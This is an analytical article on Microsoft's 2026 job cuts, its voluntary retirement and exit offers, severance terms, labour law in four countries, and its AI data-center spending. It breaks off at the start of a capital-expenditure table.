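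Bishop thought investors were the main audience. He argued that Microsoft was spending so heavily on AI that it had to show Wall Street it was controlling its other large costs, including staff. He called such programs "a bit of a tribute to Wall Street". He also said that nobody could yet directly link most layoffs to AI's efficiencies. He was speaking on the day of the announcement, before Microsoft had released the terms or the cost.

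The most practical objection was that Microsoft might lose people it needed. GeekWire reports warnings about losing engineers who had built systems the company still depends on. One manager told Bishop that he had looked at the ages and tenures of his direct reports and feared losing some very good people. As far as Bishop could tell, anyone who met the requirements could leave under the program, however much the company needed them.

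Google had tried to reduce this risk when it offered buyouts to certain US teams in 2025. According to Munis, Google senior vice president Nick Fox told staff who were performing well and excited about their work that he really hoped they would not accept. Microsoft's rule did not include performance. Moran expected buyouts to attract both people who feared being fired for poor work and people confident of finding another good job. Coleman's figure of 30% does not show how many of each group Microsoft lost.

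In April, Coleman called the VRP a "one-time" program. On 6 July, five days after the participants' last day at work, she wrote that Microsoft would "continue exploring similar approaches in the future".

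## July 2026: 4,800 jobs cut

In the same 6 July post on Microsoft's blog, Coleman announced that the company was eliminating about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, mostly in Xbox and the commercial business. She explained all the cuts by saying that technology was changing faster than at any time since she joined, and that as customers' needs changed, the company had to change what it worked on and how it organized its people. But commercial sales were growing quickly, while Xbox was shrinking and barely profitable.

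### How many jobs each business lost

Xbox accounted for about 1,600 of the 4,800 jobs, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, including many at Xbox* (2026). The other 3,200 or so were mainly in sales and consulting, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft resets sales and Xbox divisions with 4,800 job cuts*.

The number 3,200 is also how many jobs Asha Sharma, Xbox's chief executive, plans to cut over all of fiscal 2027. Nusca (2026), in *Microsoft’s Xbox will cut 3,200 jobs and divest five studios*, reported that most of the 4,800 cuts came from Xbox, perhaps because he used that full-year figure. But Sharma told her staff in a memo, published in full in Insider Gaming's *Asha Sharma’s Full Memo On Xbox Layoffs*, that Xbox was eliminating about 1,600 jobs that day and would make the remaining cuts later.

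| | Cut on 6 July 2026 | Planned for later in fiscal 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Rest of Microsoft | 3,200 | None announced | 3,200 |
| Whole company | 4,800 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

Sharma also said that four game studios would leave Xbox, but she did not make clear whether their employees count toward the 3,200. If they do, Xbox would lay off fewer than 1,600 more people.

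The 3,200 jobs were about 20% of Xbox's staff, which implies that Xbox employed roughly 16,000 people. It therefore lost about one job in ten on 6 July, while the rest of Microsoft lost about one in 65.

Microsoft's notice to Washington State listed 605 job cuts, far fewer than the 3,160 there in all of 2025. FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft to lay off 605 employees at Redmond, WA location* gives 4 September, 60 days after the announcement, as the date the jobs would end, and attributes all the cuts to the Xbox overhaul. The notice probably covered the commercial business too, because GeekWire found sales strategy jobs in it as well as game design jobs. GeekWire reports that Microsoft expected to keep about 52,000 employees in the state with continued hiring.

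The layoff came too late to affect the headcount of 223,000 that Microsoft reported for 30 June, but the company did record severance expense in the quarter ending that day. Companies generally have to record severance once they expect to pay it and can estimate the amount, which may be before they tell the employees. At least some of the layoff's cost therefore probably fell in fiscal 2026, as with the retirement program.

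### The commercial business and the Frontier Company

On 2 July, four days before the layoffs, Microsoft announced a new unit called the Microsoft Frontier Company. It places engineers and industry specialists inside customers' organizations, where they help design, build and run AI systems. The software industry calls this forward deployed engineering. Judson Althoff, who runs the commercial business, wrote on Microsoft's blog that the company was investing $2.5 billion in the unit and that 6,000 experts would work with customers. He chose Rodrigo Kede Lima, who had led sales in the Americas and Asia, as the unit's president.

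Microsoft had already tried the approach on a smaller scale. On the July earnings call, Nadella said the company had completed more than 330 such projects with 164 customers in the past year (Microsoft). In one, its engineers worked with the drug company Novo Nordisk on an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) to help analyze clinical data.

The new unit is meant to help the many Microsoft customers that, Fortune (2026) reports, have bought AI tools but struggle to show that the spending has paid off. Suppose an insurer's claims staff hardly use the Microsoft AI tools it pays for. A salesperson can offer a discount, while a Frontier engineer can connect the tools to the insurer's records and build a system that reads each claim and drafts a decision. If that system runs on Azure, the insurer pays Microsoft for more computing power as it handles more claims.

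Lane Shelton of the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft thinks Microsoft offers free deployment to earn those usage fees. Shelton told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’*, that Microsoft covers the cost of deployment to win the customer, and that the same approach had worked when it moved customers to Azure. A company with this strategy needs more people who can build systems and fewer who negotiate contracts.

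That is also the reason Microsoft gave for the commercial layoffs. In her post, Coleman linked them to the Frontier announcement, and she told GeekWire that "we need more engineering excellence in the customer space". According to GeekWire, the change removes some traditional sales and consulting jobs and adds technical jobs working directly with customers.

However, the 6,000 Frontier positions are not 6,000 new jobs. Foley's sources told her the unit looks like a makeover of existing groups, including Microsoft's consulting arm and the cloud architects who advise its customers. She could not establish whether the $2.5 billion was new money or came from existing consulting budgets. The total is about $417,000 per person, which might pay an experienced engineer for a year or two, but Microsoft did not say how long the money had to last.

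Microsoft has not said how many of the 3,200 came from the groups that became Frontier, or how many people it would hire from outside, so we can't tell whether the commercial business ended up with more people or fewer. But there is good reason to think the reorganization was more than an excuse for layoffs. Amazon announced a $1 billion unit of the same kind two days before Microsoft did, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar services.

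### Xbox's weak results and new leadership

Xbox's revenue fell by 7% in fiscal 2026, to $21.79 billion, while Microsoft's total revenue rose by 18%, according to Game World Observer. Sales of consoles and other hardware fell by 29%. Xbox brought in a little under 7% of Microsoft's revenue and employed about 7% of its people, but accounted for a third of the July job cuts.

Its profits were even weaker. In Xbox's *Next 100 Days* (2026), a staff memo that the company published in June, Sharma wrote that the business would finish the year with a margin of about 3% on an internal measure. If that measure resembles an ordinary profit margin, Xbox earned roughly $650 million. Microsoft's overall operating margin was about 47%. Excluding Activision Blizzard and its mobile games company King, Xbox had spent more than $20 billion over five years on games, its platform and console subsidies. Its annual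 revenue had fallen by almost half a billion dollars over the same period.

Sharma had run Xbox only since February, when she succeeded Phil Spencer. She had spent the previous two years as an AI executive at Microsoft, according to Hinchliffe (2026), but one of her early decisions was to drop an AI assistant for Xbox consoles. "We simply spread ourselves too thin," she told Herrera in *Xbox’s CEO on 3,200 layoffs, four studios cut, and her blunt warning* (2026).

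Sharma explained in her July memo that Xbox had bought many studios since 2018 and bet on its Game Pass subscription and on selling games for other companies' devices. Those businesses grew more slowly than Xbox expected, and it responded by adding teams. The teams that run the Xbox platform were 40% larger than at the start of the current console generation, although players and playing time had declined. Work passed through as many as 14 layers of management in some places, and Sharma wants no more than five. Nadella and Hood had also promised fewer layers in earlier rounds, but Sharma set a number that employees can check.

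Of the four studios leaving Xbox, Double Fine and Compulsion Games will become independent, while Ninja Theory and Undead Labs will get new owners. Nusca's headline and GamesBeat's *Microsoft reports strong Q2 results amid big Xbox layoffs* both give the number as five. That count may include Arkane in France, whose managers were about to consult employee representatives on its future.

Sharma wrote that "in a typical year, we lost 64 cents for every dollar we invested". GeekWire applies this to Xbox's studios in general. But in the memo, the sentence follows a remark that Microsoft is not the best home for every type of studio, so she may have meant only studios like the ones that were leaving. A loss that large across all its studios would be hard to reconcile with Xbox making any profit.

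Xbox was also paying much more for parts. By February, console storage cost it more than twice as much as it had the previous autumn, and by June the price had doubled again. Memory prices rose similarly, and Xbox could not make as many consoles as players wanted to buy. ABC News reported that investment in AI data centers had helped raise memory prices, so AI probably contributed to Xbox's difficulties and job cuts by increasing its costs, not by doing its employees' work. AI was not the main cause, since Xbox had been spending heavily for little growth long before the parts shortage. Sharma also thought the company's own decisions had left it more exposed than its competitors.

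She promised to invest as much in Xbox in fiscal 2027 as ever. If she does, much of the money saved on salaries will stay in gaming rather than pay for data centers. She also plans to halve spending on vendors, so outside workers could lose their jobs without any change in Microsoft's headcount. Nadella expects Xbox to grow again in fiscal 2027, but Hood forecast that its hardware and content revenue would both fall in the first quarter.

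### Redeployment and retirements

Of the more than 4,000 employees Microsoft had redeployed over the past year, 500 moved in July, according to Coleman's post. She was writing on 6 July, so those moves must have come at about the same time as the layoffs. A few days earlier, Quartz (2026), citing Business Insider, had reported that at least some of the people losing their jobs could choose to move to other jobs at Microsoft. If the company would otherwise have laid off all 500, the July round would have been about 5,300.

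It is harder to say how many layoffs the other moves prevented. Redeployment includes finding a new job for a marketing manager whose team has closed, which avoids a layoff, but also moving an engineer from Windows to an AI project that is short of people, which does not. Microsoft did not say how many of the 4,000 fell into each group. Coleman told GeekWire that the company was retraining engineers for AI work and for jobs with customers, so at least some of them probably moved because their skills were needed elsewhere.

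She also confirmed to GeekWire that the retirement program had made the July layoff smaller, but did not say by how much. Even if each of the roughly 2,600 retirements prevented one layoff, Microsoft would have cut about 7,400 jobs without the program, still fewer than the 9,000 it cut in July 2025. She said participation was in line with the company's expectations. If so, the program probably cost less than forecast because the employees who accepted had lower pay or less stock than expected, not because fewer took part.

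### Coleman's statement about AI

Coleman wrote that the eliminated roles "are not being replaced by AI", then immediately acknowledged that "AI is changing how work gets done". She wrote that some everyday tasks could now be automated, so everyone at the company had to keep learning new skills. GeekWire paraphrased her as saying that AI was not "directly" replacing the jobs, but she did not use that qualification in her post. Sharma did not mention AI in her July memo.

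Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told GeekWire that coding now took less of software developers' time, while product management, software design and work with customers were growing. Microsoft's notice to Washington State that day included both software engineers and product managers.

Smith also gave a financial reason for the changes, saying that Microsoft could be a strong employer only if its business succeeded. Its revenue and profit were at record levels, but its shares had fallen 30% in nine months, cutting its market value by about $1.2 trillion. According to GeekWire, investors were also pressing the company to control its operating expenses.

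Coleman warned employees that other parts of the business would need to make similar changes, but she did not predict more layoffs when GeekWire interviewed her. She said Microsoft was looking at how to make voluntary exits a regular part of its operations, possibly through an annual opt-in program.

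## October 2026: who could accept the offer and what it paid

Less than four months later, Coleman announced the Voluntary Exit Offer. In her memo of 26 October, she called it a "time-limited, voluntary program" for people "who may be considering a future outside the company". She wrote that it built on lessons from the retirement program, but that it was new and Microsoft would learn from it. In the same passage, quoted by Millward, she promised that Microsoft would keep helping employees build skills and, "where it makes sense", find other jobs inside the company.

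The memo set the conditions for accepting the offer but didn't say how much it paid. Microsoft emailed each eligible employee a link to their own terms, which included the amounts. Public information about the package comes from a few statements by company spokespeople and from Avier Advisors, the financial planning firm that had analyzed the spring program.

### Level, country and team

Employees qualify if they work in the United States, Canada, India or the United Kingdom, hold a job at level 70 or below, and belong to a team that is taking part. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer*, reported that there is no minimum age or length of service. Performance does not affect eligibility either, according to Kanchwala, in *What Are The Details Of The Voluntary Exit Package*. Martin, the 58-year-old with nine years' service who fell three points short of the retirement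 program's threshold, can therefore accept if his team is taking part, as can a 24-year-old who joined Microsoft in the summer or the best engineer in the group.

The level 70 limit excludes only a small group of top executives. Professional grades begin at 59, and the earlier retirement program stopped at 67, the grade of a senior director. Kanchwala, citing GeekWire, writes that the October limit includes general managers and some vice presidents, but not corporate vice presidents, who rank above them.

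The limits on country and team excluded far more people. Microsoft had 121,000 employees in the United States in June 2026. It has about 23,000 in India, according to The New Indian Express' *Microsoft offers voluntary exit package to 60K employees* (2026), and about 6,000 in the United Kingdom, according to a Sky News figure that Ingham cites. The 60,000 people who received the offer are 40% of the 150,000 employees in those three countries, and a smaller share once Canada is included. At least 60% of employees in the four countries therefore could not accept. Few of them can have ranked above level 70, so most must have been on teams that were not taking part.

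At the DealBook Summit on 18 November, Nadella said the aim of the offer was to make sure "at least everyone felt like they had agency in making choices" (Liverance, 2026, *Satya Nadella's Microsoft Offered 60,000 Employees a Buyout*). That seems too broad, because most employees could still only stay or resign without severance.

### Which teams took part

Coleman wrote that only some organizations were making the offer, depending on their "priorities, customer commitments and workforce needs". Malinga understood this to mean that each organization decided whether to join. Microsoft did not publish a list, but a spokesperson said that some data center, sales and marketing employees were not eligible.

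The remaining details about the teams come from anonymous sources. One gave Reuters a list of included and excluded teams, which John reproduces, and Bloomberg reported a similar list. Prokerala's *Microsoft offers voluntary exits to staff in India, US* (2026) says The Verge's sources also named CoreAI, the group that builds Microsoft's tools for AI developers. Business Insider reported that some engineering organizations and corporate functions were excluded, but did not name them.

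| Team or group | Eligible? | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Some data center, sales and marketing employees | No | Microsoft spokesperson |
| AI experiences, Copilot, finance, human resources, Xbox, Windows + Devices | Yes | Anonymous source, to Reuters |
| CoreAI | Yes | Anonymous sources, to The Verge |
| Marketing, commercial business, security | No | Anonymous source, to Reuters |
| Some engineering organizations and corporate functions | No | Business Insider |

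The spokesperson said that some marketing employees were ineligible, while Reuters's source excluded marketing as a whole. Both could be right if, for example, the central marketing organization was ineligible but people who market games inside Xbox could accept. The Reuters list also has a large gap, because it doesn't show whether the engineers who build Azure were eligible. They may work in one of the engineering organizations that Business Insider referred to.

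John thinks the list roughly shows where Microsoft wants to keep people, which is in running data centers, selling to businesses and protecting customers from attack. This is reasonable and fits Coleman's mention of customer commitments. But the list does not neatly separate AI teams from older products, because staff in Copilot and CoreAI can also take the offer. Microsoft would have little reason to pay them to leave if it only wanted to move people from older businesses into AI.

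Microsoft's commercial business and Xbox lost the most jobs in July. The commercial business, which had just reorganized around engineers who work with customers, reportedly did not take part in the offer. Xbox reportedly did, while it still had about 1,600 of its planned job cuts to make by June 2027. An Xbox employee who expects to be laid off can leave now with severance. Each such departure might save a colleague's job, although Microsoft has not said that it will count departures toward the planned cuts.

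Choosing by team is also an imprecise way to reshape a workforce. Microsoft could include Windows and exclude security, but within Windows the reported rules do not distinguish between a product manager whose work is disappearing and an engineer who is the only one who understands part of the system.

### What a US employee would receive

A Microsoft spokesperson told Herrera that payments would depend on length of service and that the terms would be consistent with the company's standard separation packages, which start at eight weeks' pay in the United States.

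Ingham reports that, according to the outside firm Avier Advisors, cash severance in the US runs from eight to 39 weeks of base pay, at two weeks for every six months of service. Avier also says that stock continues to vest for 12 months, Microsoft pays for four months of career coaching, and anyone who accepts cannot return to the company for two years. Avier is the only source for the two-week rate, the 12 months of vesting, the length of the coaching and the bar on rehiring.

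The 39-week maximum has better support. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft's severance package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay*, reported the same maximum for employees laid off in July, and Microsoft says the October package is equivalent to its standard severance.

Employees may not all earn severance at the same rate. Kanchwala writes that Microsoft's standard severance depends on level as well as length of service. The spring program paid directors at twice the rate of employees below them, and according to Avier Advisors' *Microsoft's voluntary retirement program*, a standard layoff package for directors uses a similar formula. The two-week rate reported for October may therefore apply only to directors and more senior staff, with one week for everyone else. That would fit Microsoft's statement about standard severance, but the company has not confirmed it.

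The table works out both rates for three employees who each earn a base salary of $200,000, or about $3,846 a week.

| Time at Microsoft | At two weeks per six months | At one week per six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 weeks, raised to 8: about $31,000 | 2 weeks, raised to 8: about $31,000 |
| 6 years | 24 weeks: about $92,000 | 12 weeks: about $46,000 |
| 12 years | 48 weeks, capped at 39: $150,000 | 24 weeks: about $92,000 |

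The employee with one year's service gets the same amount at either rate, because the minimum applies. The other two would get about $46,000 and $58,000 less at the lower rate. At two weeks per six months, the minimum raises the payment for anyone with less than two years' service, and the cap takes effect at just under ten years, as it did for directors in the spring.

These sums can also be judged by how long they replace a salary. For someone who leaves on 31 December, eight weeks' pay lasts until late February 2027, 24 weeks' pay until mid-June, and 39 weeks' pay until the end of September. An employee who starts another job in January comes out ahead by nearly the whole amount. One who is still looking in October has lost money even with the largest payment. The losses start earlier than these dates suggest, because the payments replace only base pay, not bonuses or stock.

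### Stock, health coverage and the bar on returning

For well-paid technical staff, the stock terms may matter more than the cash. The engineer in the earlier example, who leaves with 200 unvested shares, would receive 100 of them with 12 more months of vesting, instead of 50 with six months.

The sums are larger for senior employees. Suppose the 12-year employee has stock worth $150,000 vesting in each of the next three years. He would keep the first $150,000 and forfeit $300,000, which is twice the maximum cash payment on his salary. An employee with little unvested stock gives up much less by accepting, so the package will probably appeal least to people who recently received large stock awards.

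Twelve months is also longer than the six months that retirement program participants with less than 24 years' service ordinarily received. Kanchwala describes the October package as less generous than the retirement program. Its health coverage was less generous, but if Avier's figure is correct, its stock terms were not less generous for every employee.

The October package leaves out the retirement program's extended health coverage. It subsidizes coverage only for a fixed period, and Microsoft has not made the length public. If it matches the six months that Avier Advisors reports for a standard layoff, the subsidy would end around the end of June 2027, when a 60-year-old would still be about four and a half years away from Medicare.

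Older employees can draw on retirement savings to cover part of the gap, but the tax rules are easy to get wrong. Liverance gives the example of a 57-year-old who accepts the offer and needs $5,000 a month for 18 months, a total of $90,000. Because she is leaving in or after the year she turned 55, she can withdraw the money from her Microsoft 401(k), a workplace retirement account, and pay only income tax. If she first moves the whole account into an individual retirement account, she owes an additional 10% tax on the withdrawals, or $9,000. The age-55 exemption applies to anyone who leaves an employer at that age, not only to people who accept the offer.

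The reported bar on rehiring would last until the end of 2028, which would stop an employee from collecting nine months' pay and then taking a job on another Microsoft team. People who are unhappy with their present job but not with the company would have to choose between looking for a transfer, which Coleman's memo encouraged, and taking the money. Two years is a long time for someone who specializes in a Microsoft product and lives near its headquarters, because Microsoft is the largest employer of people with those skills.

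### When employees had to decide

The memo gives no closing date, and press reports give three different deadlines. On the day of the announcement, GeekWire and Herrera said that employees had until the first week of December. Avier's timeline gives the deadline for signing the separation agreement as 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 9 December. Indian staff had until 1 December, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Announces Voluntary Exit Offer For 60,000 Eligible Employees Globally* (2026) and The New Indian Express.

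For US employees, 9 December is the best-supported deadline. It comes from a timeline that gives an exact hour, whereas reporters wrote "the first week of December" before employees had had time to study their documents. That date also gives employees 45 days from the announcement, the minimum US law requires when a group exit program asks workers aged 40 or over to give up age-discrimination claims. A deadline in the first week of December would have been too early to meet that requirement.

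Both dates could still be correct if the process has two steps. In the spring program, the deadline for signing came two weeks after the deadline for accepting. Microsoft may have asked for a first answer in early December and a signature by the 9th. Avier's timeline gives employees seven days after signing to withdraw, so someone who signs on 9 December has until the 16th. Microsoft will therefore not have a final count until about two weeks before people leave on 31 December.

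Ingham notes that Avier's timeline does not specify whether its dates apply in every country, and the Indian reports suggest they may not. If those reports are right, the window in India had closed by 6 December, while employees in the US were still deciding.

### Terms in the UK, India and Canada

The published figures, including the eight-week minimum, are for the US. Microsoft says that terms in the other three countries, the UK, India and Canada, vary with local labor law and follow its standard severance there, but it has not published amounts for any of them.

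Free Press Journal reports that the package in India is understood to include severance pay, health insurance and career support, broadly the same elements as in the US. Public systems pay for most medical care in the UK and Canada, so continued health coverage is worth less to employees there than to Americans, and they would look mainly at the cash and stock.

Microsoft has not said how many of the 60,000 employees are in each of the four countries. If it made the offer to the same share of staff in each country, roughly 9,000 people in India and 2,400 in the UK could accept. The true numbers may be quite different because teams are not spread evenly across countries. India, for example, has large engineering and support operations, and some engineering organizations did not take part. When Sky News asked how many British employees would receive the offer, Microsoft's UK press office said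 it had no details to add.

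## How the offer differs from a layoff

An employee who accepts the Voluntary Exit Offer gets much the same severance as one whom Microsoft lays off. According to *Microsoft offers voluntary exit to 60,000 employees* (MK, 2026), Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, that it does not call the program a buyout because it offers no financial incentive to leave beyond its standard terms. But someone who resigns ordinarily gets no severance, so the offer still pays employees for resigning.

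Business Insider's review of offer documents resolves most of the doubt about the pay rates. According to Tech Times UK's *Microsoft Gives 60,000 Staff Chance to Walk Away With Cash* (2026), US employees at level 64 and below get one week of base pay for every six months of service, and those at levels 65 to 67 get two weeks. Level 68 employees get 12 months' salary. The two-week rate that Avier Advisors gave for October therefore does not apply to everyone.

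| | October offer | Standard US layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The employee | Microsoft |
| Who is covered | About 60,000 people on participating teams in four countries | The people whose jobs Microsoft eliminates |
| Pay | Standard severance, by level and length of service | The same, according to Microsoft |
| Health coverage | A fixed period, length not public | Typically up to six months of premiums |
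| Stock | Vesting continues for 6 or 12 months, depending on length of service | Vesting continues for a set period (six months in 2023) |
| Notice | 66 days from announcement to departure | Usually 60 days, often without work |
| Returning to Microsoft | Reportedly not for two years | No general bar reported |
| Number of departures | Unknown until employees decide | Microsoft sets it in advance |

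The layoff column draws mainly on Avier Advisors, which compared a standard package with the spring retirement program, and on Nadella's January 2023 memo, in which he promised 60 days' notice whether or not the law required it. Avier says the weeks a laid-off employee spends on the payroll without working reduce the net severance. People who accept the October offer keep working until 31 December, so they may receive slightly more than laid-off employees if they get their full severance in addition to their pay for those weeks.

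UC Today gives a different formula for Microsoft's standard severance: 12 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. Under that formula, an employee at level 63 with six years' service would get 24 weeks' pay if laid off but only 12 by volunteering under the October offer. The formula may describe an older or more generous round. The offer documents and Microsoft's statement that the two packages match are better evidence for 2026.

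### What an employee gains by volunteering

The offer is worth most to people who were going to leave anyway. An engineer who had planned to resign in January to start a business can leave on 31 December with severance instead of nothing.

For someone who wants to stay, fear of a layoff is a poor financial reason to accept. Suppose Tom is at level 63, has six years' service and earns $156,000 a year, or $3,000 a week. If he accepts, he gets 12 weeks' pay, or $36,000. If he stays and Microsoft lays him off at the end of June 2027, he will have earned another $78,000 in salary, and his extra service will have raised his severance to $39,000. To match that after accepting, he would have to earn about $81,000 elsewhere in those six months.

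This calculation assumes that a later layoff would pay on the same terms, which Microsoft has not promised. Tom would also have done better to accept if he later lost his job for poor performance and got no severance, or had to look for work when many other people were looking. But if he accepts, he gives up any chance of moving to another team and may not qualify for unemployment benefits. US states normally pay these to people who have been laid off but often refuse people who quit, and they differ in how they treat buyouts.

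Employees on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker to a sponsoring employer, face a stricter deadline. They generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the United States. If they leave Microsoft on 31 December, that period ends on 1 March 2027. The same limit applies after a layoff, but employees who accept the offer start the 60 days by choice.

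Domenique Camacho Moran, the employment lawyer, told Munis that employees offered a buyout can use the waiting period to look for another job before they decide. The October offer gave US staff about six weeks to do this. In a layoff, employees usually start looking after the employer has made its decision.

### US notice rules and age-discrimination waivers

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff. At a site as large as Microsoft's headquarters, the requirement ordinarily applies when 500 or more people lose their jobs within 30 days. Washington State's law, in force since July 2025, sets the threshold at 50 job losses.

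Both laws exclude voluntary departures from the count. Microsoft therefore did not need to give 60 days' notice of the October offer, though the 66 days between the announcement and the departure date would have met the requirement. The exclusion also means the state will not receive a list of the job titles of people who accept. Such lists were the best public evidence of which occupations lost jobs in 2025, and nothing comparable is likely to appear for this program.

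An employee can legally be considered to have left voluntarily even when layoffs are certain. In *Ellis v. DHL Express* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled on Chicago-area workers who had taken severance after DHL announced it was ending its domestic US service. The court held that they had left voluntarily, so they did not count toward the number of job losses that would have required notice. Microsoft's employees had far less reason than DHL's to think their jobs were ending.

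A separate law, the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, accounts for the length of the decision window. Employers usually pay severance only to people who sign away their right to sue. Under the act, a worker aged 40 or over who gives up age-discrimination claims in a group program must have at least 45 days to consider the agreement and seven days to revoke it after signing. The employer must also disclose the job titles and ages of the people eligible, and the ages of those in the same job category or unit who are not. It may not pressure someone to sign by threatening to withdraw the offer early.

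The 45 days run from the employer's final offer. If Microsoft sent the individual terms on 26 October and that counts as the first day, the 9 December deadline is the 45th. Counting from the 27th would leave the deadline a day short, so Microsoft's lawyers presumably counted from the 26th or allowed for the difference in the documents. The spring retirement program was similar, giving employees 46 days to sign and seven more to withdraw.

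Given these dates, the waiver rules very likely set the US timetable. The rules do not help explain why Microsoft chose a voluntary program, because the same 45 days apply when an employer offers severance in a group layoff.

### The UK, India and Canada

UK law distinguishes less clearly between volunteers and people who lose their jobs against their will. An employer that proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must begin consulting their representatives at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if it proposes 100 or more redundancies. An employer that fails to consult may have to pay each affected worker up to 180 days' pay, double the maximum before April 2026.

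People who volunteer for redundancy can count toward the threshold, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Optare Group v TGWU* (2007), but the employer in that case had already said it needed to cut jobs. Microsoft has not announced redundancies alongside the October offer in the UK, so it could argue that those who accept are resigning by agreement. Even if they count, the 66 days before departure leave enough time for either consultation period.

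The American 45-day rule does not apply in Britain. There, an employee must get independent advice before signing away claims such as unfair dismissal, and Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, recommends at least ten days to consider the agreement. If UK staff do have until 9 December, Microsoft has probably applied its US timetable to them. Ingham notes that the deadline, 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 9 December, is 7:59 a.m. on 10 December in the UK.

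India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, does not count voluntary retirement as retrenchment, the Indian term for dismissing surplus workers. A retrenched worker is ordinarily owed a month's notice and 15 days' pay for each year of service. The code's protections do not cover most managers, and how far they apply to software engineers is disputed. The reported deadline of 1 December gave Indian staff 36 days to decide, less time than US law would have required for an employee over 40.

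Canadian rules vary by province. Ontario requires at least eight weeks' notice when an employer terminates 50 or more people within four weeks, rising to 16 weeks for 500 or more. A genuine resignation does not trigger these rules.

### Which employees leave

In a layoff, an employer can keep the people it values most, but in a voluntary program those people may be the most likely to leave because they can find other work most easily. Economists call this adverse selection.

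Suppose Tom's colleague Elena has the same level, service and salary, so each would get $36,000. Elena has a job offer from another company at the same salary, starting four weeks after she leaves. She would lose $12,000 in pay between jobs and finish $24,000 ahead. Tom expects to need 39 weeks to find similar work, so he would lose $117,000 in pay and finish $81,000 behind. So Elena accepts Microsoft's offer and Tom stays. If other employers want Elena because she is the better engineer, Microsoft has paid to lose the person it would rather have kept.

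Unvested stock can change Elena's decision. If she has $40,000 of shares vesting in each of the next three years, and vesting continues for only six months after she leaves, she keeps $20,000 and forfeits $100,000. Accepting would now leave her $76,000 worse off, unless her new employer makes up the loss, as technology companies often do for people they want to hire. Valued employees tend to hold more stock, so the vesting rules give Microsoft some protection against losing them.

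Weak performers may also want to go, since leaving with severance is better than being dismissed without it. Google tried to encourage this in its 2025 program. In a memo quoted by Munis, Nick Fox asked strong performers to stay and offered an exit to people "having difficulty meeting the expectations of your role". Microsoft has not published a similar appeal.

Research on a large public program suggests that an employer can lose experienced people without harming its results. In *Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement*, Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim (2014) studied an Illinois program from the early 1990s that let teachers retire early with better pensions. They compared schools with many highly experienced teachers, which stood to lose more of them, with schools that had few. The program did not lower test scores, and in most cases it probably raised them.

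The Illinois program resembled Microsoft's spring offer more than its October one, because it selected people by age and service. The study measured the combined effect of all the departures, so we can't tell from it whether the best teachers were the most likely to leave. A school can also replace one mathematics teacher with another, whereas a software company may have only one or two people who understand an old system.

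### How choosing teams limits the losses

Microsoft protects itself mainly by letting its business leaders decide which teams take part. Stan reports that, according to The Verge's sources, the company also left out its quantum computing group. A leader who needs everyone on a small specialist team can keep the whole team out of the program.

A low take-up also limits the damage within a participating team. If three engineers on a team understand an essential system and each independently has a 5% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. At the spring program's take-up of roughly 30%, it would be about 66%. In practice the decisions may not be independent, since one engineer's departure can increase colleagues' workload or prompt them to leave too.

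Microsoft has not said publicly whether it can refuse an eligible employee who accepts. Some employers reserve that right in the terms of a voluntary program. The UK government advises employers to tell staff that volunteering for redundancy does not guarantee selection. Microsoft has said that performance is not a factor, which suggests that it does not plan to turn down its best people, but the separation agreement could still give it some discretion. Without that discretion, a manager who wanted to keep Elena would have to persuade her with a better job, more pay or new stock.

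### A choice for staff or pressure before layoffs

Coleman, quoted by Millward, described the offer as part of an effort to create, "where possible, more ways for employees to shape their next chapter". Employees who were already thinking of leaving can now take severance that Microsoft would otherwise have given only to people it laid off.

Windows Central's *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees* raises the possibility that layoffs will follow. It says that companies of Microsoft's size commonly offer a voluntary exit first, and points out that Microsoft announced its retirement program in April and job cuts in July. That is a single precedent, and Coleman has said the retirements made the July layoff smaller. But it shows that Microsoft was willing to use both methods within three months, and that voluntary departures did not remove the need for layoffs.

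Microsoft has not promised that people who decline the October offer will keep their jobs. This matters most at Xbox, which had already announced cuts for the rest of the fiscal year. MK reports that Xbox cut another 268 jobs after the July round. If those count toward the 1,600 cuts Xbox still had to make, about 1,330 cuts remain in a business of roughly 14,000 people, or about one job in 11. Xbox employees weighing the offer therefore know that layoffs are likely, while employees in finance have only a general reason to worry.

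The terms suggest that Microsoft did not design the offer to push large numbers of people out. A spokesperson told OPB that the company expected fewer people to accept than in the spring, partly because the retirement program had paid more generously to encourage people to accept. If Microsoft had wanted thousands more departures in October, it could have improved the package again. Instead it offered what an employee could expect in a layoff, which gives people who want to stay little reason to leave early.

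Even so, an employee may accept out of fear. Tom can work out that waiting is worth more to him on paper, but he has watched Microsoft cut jobs repeatedly since 2023 and does not know whether his team is next. The company could reduce that pressure by promising participating teams a period without layoffs, or by guaranteeing today's severance terms to anyone it lays off in 2027, but it has not publicly done either.

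## Spending on AI data centers, fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2027

On 28 October 2026, two days after announcing the offer, Microsoft reported capital expenditure of $45.2 billion for July to September, more than in any earlier quarter. Its accounts contain a fair amount of evidence that it had plenty of cash and made the offer to keep costs from growing faster than revenue, and little evidence that it was running short of cash.

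### Two measures of the same spending

When a 15-year finance lease on a data center begins, Microsoft adds the lease's full value to its headline capital expenditure, although it pays the rent over 15 years. The narrower figure in its cash flow statement covers only cash paid for property and equipment during the period and excludes these leases.

Microsoft's capital expenditure was $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026, according to the company's transcript of its July earnings call. That included $5.6 billion of finance leases, leaving about $35.4 billion of purchases. Microsoft paid $35.8 billion in cash. The two amounts differ slightly because Microsoft may receive equipment in one quarter and pay for it in another.

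| Fiscal year | Capital expenditure, including finance leases | As a share of revenue | Cash paid for property and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
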